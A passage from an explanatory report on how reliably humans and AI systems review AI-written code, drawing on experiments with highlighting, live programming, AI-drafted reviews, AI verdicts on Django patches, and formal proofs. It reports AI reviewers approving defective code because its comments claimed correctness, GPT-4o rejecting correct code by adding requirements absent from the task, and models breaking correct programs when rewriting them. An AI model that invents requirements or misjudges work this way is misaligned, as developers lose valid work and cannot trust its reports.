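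Comments and change descriptions are less reliable, because they may correctly describe what the code should do even when the code doesn't do it. In *Validating AI-Generated Code with Live Programming*, Ferdowsi, Huang and colleagues (2023) asked people to judge AI suggestions for a function that finds the most common pair of letters in a string and, if pairs tie, returns the one that comes first alphabetically. One suggestion began with a comment stating the tie rule, but the code didn't follow it. A participant chose that suggestion partly because of its comments and didn't notice the error.

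AI reviewers can make the same mistake. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* describes a faulty change to Selenium, a tool for controlling web browsers, that every tested model approved. The code comment and the pull request description both stated the intended behaviour, and the models took this as evidence that the code worked.

### Instructions and checklists

Braz and colleagues found a large benefit from asking reviewers to focus on security. They also gave some participants a security checklist, but even a version tailored to the change brought no significant further improvement. The instruction may already have provided most of the benefit.

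In *An Empirical Comparative Study of Checklist based and Ad Hoc Code Reading*, reviewers with a checklist found about 35% of the defects, and those who read in their own way found about 43%. The groups did not differ significantly in defects found, effort or false positives, though the checklist group reported slightly more false positives.

Telling reviewers to look for security flaws helps only if someone suspects that kind of flaw. It could also make them more willing to report flaws that aren't there.

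### Highlighting uncertain code

A language model calculates a probability for every token it writes, so a code editor can highlight the least probable ones. In *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough*, Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested such highlighting with 30 employees of a large technology company. Each participant had up to ten minutes to correct each of three short Python programs from OpenAI's Codex. One program had no highlights, one had highlights on improbable tokens, and one had highlights on tokens that people were likely to edit.

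To find the likely edits, the researchers asked six other people to repair each program using its tests. They then highlighted the tokens that at least four of the six had changed.

| Highlighted tokens | Minutes per program | Tests passed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9.3 | 38% |
| Improbable tokens | 9.6 | 30% |
| Likely edits | 8.6 | 50% |

Participants worked significantly faster with likely edits highlighted than with improbable tokens highlighted. They were also faster than with no highlights, but that difference fell just short of significance (p = .066). The differences in tests passed were not significant, and highlighting improbable tokens had no measurable benefit.

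Improbable tokens are often harmless. A model that could choose among ten good variable names may give each a low probability, but it may give a high probability to code based on a misread requirement. In Mehta's study, GPT-5 apparently repeated the same misreading in multiple patches, and highlights based on its token probabilities would be unlikely to expose such an error.

Programmers can miss an edge case even when the highlights are accurate. One program wrote numbers in base 7 but added an extra 0 to every result. Highlighting likely edits marked only that 0. Deleting it made all the tests pass, but the program still failed on one untested input, probably the number 0. Three of the nine participants who saw likely edits highlighted submitted this incomplete fix, as did three of the ten who saw improbable tokens highlighted and two of the eleven who saw no highlights. These numbers are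 too small to show whether the highlights made the mistake more common.

The likely-edit highlights also benefited from repairs that other people had already made to the same programs. A real tool wouldn't have such repairs for a new pull request, so it would have to predict the edits from past changes to other code.

### Live program values

Live programming shows the values of a program's variables next to the code and updates them as the programmer types. Ferdowsi and colleagues built a Python editor with this feature and tested it on 17 people, 15 of them students. Eight had the live display, while the other nine could run the code and print values themselves.

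A simplified version of a faulty suggestion for the letter-pair task might contain this loop:

```python
for pair, count in counts.items():
    if count >= best:
        best, answer = count, pair
```

If two pairs tie, the loop returns the later one. A live display shows both counts and the answer, so the tie is easy to notice. The obvious repair, replacing `>=` with `>`, can still be wrong because it returns the pair that occurs first in the string, which may not be the first alphabetically.

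Three of the nine people without the display submitted a wrong answer to this task and believed it was correct. One of them never ran the code, and the other two tested only one suggestion. On a data-analysis task, three people without the display ran out of time before they worked out which suggestions were right. Nobody with the display failed in either way.

The difference was not statistically significant for either task (p = .206). With groups this small, five of the nine people without the display would have had to fail for the result to be significant. The experiment is therefore encouraging but weak evidence. The groups also didn't differ significantly in speed or confidence.

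A live display shows what code does only for the inputs someone tries. The example string in the letter-pair task contained a tie, so anyone who looked at the values could see the problem. In the page-count function, a live display with 95 items would show a quotient of 9 and a result of 10, which both look right. To see the error, the reviewer would have to think of trying exactly 100 items.

### Starting from an AI-written review

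Many teams let an AI reviewer comment on a change before a person reads it. *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues, 2024) reports the controlled study of AI-written reviews mentioned earlier, which involved 29 developers with an average of 11 years' programming experience. The researchers put 48 issues into 12 small Java and Python programs. Most were maintainability problems such as duplicated code, but some were logic errors, such as a conversion to hexadecimal that used base 8 instead of 16.

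The developers reviewed some programs without help and others starting from a review by GPT-4. In a third condition, they received a review that the researchers had written but presented as automated, and that listed every seeded issue. The developers completed 24 reviews in each condition.

| | No help | GPT-4 review | Complete review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average number of issues in the final review | 7.7 | 11.8 | 9.6 |
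| Seeded issues found (median) | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| Different lines commented on, all reviewers together | 484 | 371 | 407 |

Developers who had GPT-4's help kept 89% of its points on average, so their reviews were longer. But they found no more of the seeded issues than reviewers without help, and two outside developers rated those issues as more severe than the additional points from GPT-4. Developers with GPT-4's help tended to comment on the same lines as it did, while reviewers without help spread their comments more widely.

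GPT-4's reviews contained 42% of the seeded issues on average. Developers who kept those issues and then searched as thoroughly as someone without help would have ended up with about 71%, assuming that people and GPT-4 miss issues independently. The real figure would be lower because some issues are hard for both. But the developers' final reviews contained 50%, which suggests that they largely stopped searching for themselves. OpenAI's contractors likewise added little to CriticGPT's drafts.

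The experiment was small, so it can't rule out that starting from GPT-4's review moderately helps or moderately harms people's ability to find issues. If people find an issue half the time without help, the results are compatible with them finding it anywhere from about 33% to 66% of the time when they start from the review.

A narrower hint may not have the same effect. *First Come First Served* (2022) describes an earlier experiment in which showing reviewers one existing comment about a bug did not make them overlook other kinds of defect. Reviewers can see that a single comment is not a complete review, but they may mistake a page of comments for one.

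The AI-written reviews did not make developers more confident. Even the complete review saved no time, because people had to understand each comment and check it against the code. *Automated Code Review In Practice* found that human comments per pull request did not fall significantly when a company introduced an AI reviewer.

Tufano and colleagues suggest showing reviewers the AI review only after they have submitted their own. Reviewers would still search for errors independently, but the process would take longer, and the study did not test this approach.

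### An AI reviewer's verdict on 90 Django patches

An AI reviewer can also decide by itself whether a change should go ahead. Shen and colleagues tested this in November 2026 on the 90 agent-written Django patches described earlier, of which 55 were wrong and 35 were correct according to the corrected labels.

The reviewer worked in a sealed environment without internet access. It received the issue and the project's code with the patch applied, and it could write and run its own tests. It was told to reject a patch only if the patch failed to meet a requirement or had a functional defect that mattered. Each model reviewed every patch at low, medium and high effort settings, which control how much work the model does before it answers.

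| Model and effort | Wrong patches accepted | Correct patches rejected | Average cost per review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5, low | 37 of 55 (67%) | 2 of 35 (6%) | $0.044 |
| Opus 5.5, medium | 26 (47%) | 2 (6%) | $0.095 |
| Opus 5.5, high | 25 (45%) | 2 (6%) | $0.120 |
| Sonnet 5.5, low | 36 (65%) | 2 (6%) | $0.023 |
| Sonnet 5.5, medium | 33 (60%) | 3 (9%) | $0.027 |
| Sonnet 5.5, high | 27 (49%) | 3 (9%) | $0.047 |
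| Haiku 5.5, low | 43 (78%) | 2 (6%) | $0.002 |
| Haiku 5.5, medium | 35 (64%) | 7 (20%) | $0.004 |
| Haiku 5.5, high | 28 (51%) | 4 (11%) | $0.008 |

The researchers registered their predictions for Opus before the main experiment. As predicted, Opus accepted fewer wrong patches at high effort than at low effort, and medium effort was at most 15 percentage points worse than high. Medium effort cost 20% less than high effort, but the researchers had predicted 30%.

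Haiku also accepted significantly fewer wrong patches at high effort than at low effort. Sonnet's improvement was not quite significant after a correction for multiple tests. Both results are exploratory, because the researchers chose the hypotheses after collecting the data.

If one patch in six is wrong, as the SWE-ABS tests indicate for Django, then 167 of every 1,000 patches would be wrong. Opus at high effort would block about 91 of these and accept the other 76, but it would also block about 48 correct patches. Accepted patches would be 91% correct, up from 83% without the review. That is useful, but a team couldn't rely on the AI reviewer alone.

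Two of the three authors work at Trust My Bot, which develops a system that requires every code upload to pass an AI review. They have an interest in the subject, but their finding that every setting accepted at least 45% of the wrong patches does little to promote such systems.

### How 32 disputed patches change the result

Neither accuracy prediction holds for any of the three models when the analysis excludes the 32 wrong patches whose failing test may require more than the issue did. High effort is no longer significantly more accurate than low effort at the chosen threshold, and medium effort can no longer be shown to be close to high effort.

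Of the 23 remaining wrong patches, Opus accepted 13 at low effort and 8 at high effort. This drop of 22 percentage points is the same as in the full sample, but the evidence for it is weaker (p = .063), in large part because the sample is smaller.

The apparent benefit of extra effort also depends on how the disputed patches are labelled. Under the researchers' labels, Opus caught more wrong patches at high effort without rejecting more correct ones, and its d' rose from about 1.1 to 1.7. If all 32 disputed patches are correct, however, Opus rejected 10 of 67 correct patches at low effort (15%) and 17 at high effort (25%), and its d' rose only from about 0.9 to 1.1. Most of the additional catches would then come from Opus rejecting patches more readily, rather than from it distinguishing correct patches from wrong ones more accurately.

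Across all models and settings, 290 reviews accepted a wrong patch, but 111 of them described the defect that made it wrong. Language models identified these 111 reviews, and no person checked the classification. The reviewer may have decided that the issue didn't require the missing behaviour. A person who reads the comments as well as the verdict could disagree, especially if they know what the project needs.

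Public projects such as Django may also be an unusual test, because the models have probably seen the official fixes in training. From the issue text alone, Opus reproduced all the missing lines of the official fix for 38 of 67 issues. Knowing the fix didn't seem to help, since at high effort Opus accepted 57% of the wrong patches for those 38 issues and 31% for the rest. A patch may seem right because it resembles a remembered fix, although the 38 issues may also have been harder to review.

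### False alarms and harmful rewrites

Older AI reviewers rejected correct code much more often. In *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, Jin and Chen (2026) gave five models correct and buggy solutions to more than 700 short programming tasks. The models had to decide, without running the code, whether each solution met its requirement.

On one set of tasks, GPT-4o caught a few more bugs but raised many more false alarms when asked for more detail. It rejected 26% of the correct solutions when it only had to answer yes or no, 59% when it also had to explain its answer, and 73% when it had to explain and propose a fix. The share of buggy solutions it accepted fell from 2.4% to zero. The effect was weaker or inconsistent in other models.

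In 14% of the explanations for rejecting correct code, the model added a requirement that wasn't in the task. Some of the other rejections may have been justified, because benchmark solutions labelled as correct can contain errors. Opus 5.5 rejected far fewer correct patches in the Django experiment, but it was a newer model and could run the code.

An AI reviewer that rewrites code can also break a correct program. In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 solve 116 programming-contest problems. Without running the code, each model then reviewed the solutions and rewrote any it thought needed changing.

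| Writer | No review | Claude as reviewer | GPT-5.5 as reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.4% | 91.4% | 82.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 71.6% | 89.7% | 84.5% |

When GPT-5.5 reviewed Claude's programs, it repaired three faulty ones and broke 13 correct ones. When Claude reviewed GPT-5.5's programs, it repaired 26 and broke five. Even after Claude's review, GPT-5.5's programs solved a slightly smaller share of the problems than Claude's own unreviewed programs, so Claude may have helped partly by solving the problems again rather than by finding particular errors.

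### The case for replacing human reviewers

Human review of AI code may be too unreliable to keep. In *The End of Code Review*, Monperrus (2026) argues from existing research, rather than a new experiment, that agents should take over most of it.

Monperrus argues that a second, independent agent should review most changes, and that people should write precise requirements and handle the risky or uncertain cases. Monperrus reasons that people often miss deep logic errors even in code written by other people, and that they approve AI-generated code without much scrutiny because it looks right, passes its tests and arrives faster than anyone can read it. Their review therefore delays the work and gives the team a false sense of security. An agent can read every affected file, run the tests and check the thousandth change as carefully as the first.

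Much of the evidence on human reviewers supports the first half of this argument. But the argument also depends on agents doing better, which a benchmark from October 2026 partly tests.

For *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and Microsoft collected 1,000 pull requests, each with a known bug, from 98 open-source projects. Human reviewers had caught half of the bugs before the merge, and people found the rest only afterwards. The researchers counted a bug as caught by an agent if it appeared among the agent's five most important comments.

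The best agent used Claude Opus 5 and caught 71.9% of the bugs. It caught 64.2% of those that had escaped human review, which strongly supports using agents. But it missed about 20% of the bugs that human reviewers had caught, so a team that dropped human review would miss some bugs it now catches.

Human reviewers caught 50% of the bugs in this collection only because the researchers chose equal numbers of caught and escaped bugs, so the figure doesn't measure how often people catch bugs, and comparing it with 71.9% would be misleading. The researchers calculate that people and the best agent would together catch 82.1%, assuming people would still find everything they found before. The experiment by Tufano and colleagues gives a reason to doubt this assumption, at least if people see the agent's comments first.

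The benchmark also doesn't measure false alarms. The best agent made about six comments on each change, and the researchers checked only whether one of them matched the known bug. The others may have been valuable or wrong, so we can't tell how much work it would take a reviewer to sort through the agent's comments.

Agents' performance fell by up to 25.5% on 800 further changes from two large company projects. Only 22.8% of the bugs there were visible in the changed lines, compared with 46.1% in the open-source projects. Finding the rest often required knowledge of the project. In the open-source tests, agents usually opened the right file but often failed to work out what was wrong with it.

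Monperrus acknowledges that agents can miss defects and proposes requiring several to agree before a change goes ahead. The benchmark tested a similar arrangement, in which one agent combined the findings of three different models. Compared with a single agent, this raised the detection rate by 1.2 percentage points for bugs caught before the merge and 3.8 points for those found later, at roughly three and a half times the cost. Three reviews by the same model did at least as well, so the different models may miss many of the same bugs.

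Agents are improving quickly. The best result in the benchmark rose from 47.7% for a model released in February 2026 to 71.9% for one released in July. But the newer Opus 5.5 accepted nearly half of the wrong Django patches, which were harder to judge because they had already passed a set of tests.

The case for replacement is strongest for small, routine changes with a clear written requirement and little at stake, and the benchmark paper also describes unsupervised operation as reasonable there. The case is weakest for misread requirements. Monperrus would leave any change to people if its correctness depends on requirements the agent hasn't received. This exception could be large, because a team often can't tell that a requirement is missing until someone who knows the product looks at the result.

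### Machine-checked proofs

A proof can show that a program has a certain property for every input the proof covers, whereas a test shows only that the program works for particular inputs. A computer verifies each step of a machine-checked proof, so reviewers don't have to read the proof or trust the person or model that wrote it. They also don't have to search the code for errors that the property rules out.

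Such proofs used to take too much work for most software. Verifying seL4, the core of an operating system, took 20 person-years. In *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026), Anthropic describes a project with its partner Theorem in which Claude wrote machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries. Claude sometimes had to fix a bug before it could prove a property.

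Claude proved that certain test programs built from a library for RISC-V processors can't crash with a memory error. The proof covers all inputs up to a fixed size, which ordinary testing couldn't practically do. A similar proof could rule out the use-after-free error in the students' shopping-list programs.

The RISC-V proof covers only programs that do one thing at a time and inputs below the size limit. A reader has to check that these conditions match how people will use the library. The proof also doesn't show that the library calculates the right results, since a program can handle memory correctly and still have a bug such as offering an empty eleventh page.

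Proofs can cover correct results too, if someone states what "correct" means. For the page-count function, an obvious property is that there must be room for every item:

pages × size ≥ items

The faulty function satisfies this for every list and every positive page size. With 100 items it returns 11 pages, which have room for 110. A proof checker would accept the proof, and the proof would be valid, but the error would remain. To exclude it, the specification also has to state that one page fewer would be too few:

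(pages − 1) × size < items

With 100 items and 11 pages, the left side is 100, which isn't less than 100, so the faulty function fails. The correct formula satisfies both properties.

Even these two properties may not describe what the site's owner wants. They require zero pages for an empty list, so a program proved to satisfy them would still be wrong if the owner wants one blank page. The reviewer no longer has to check the arithmetic, but still has to ask the owner about the empty list.
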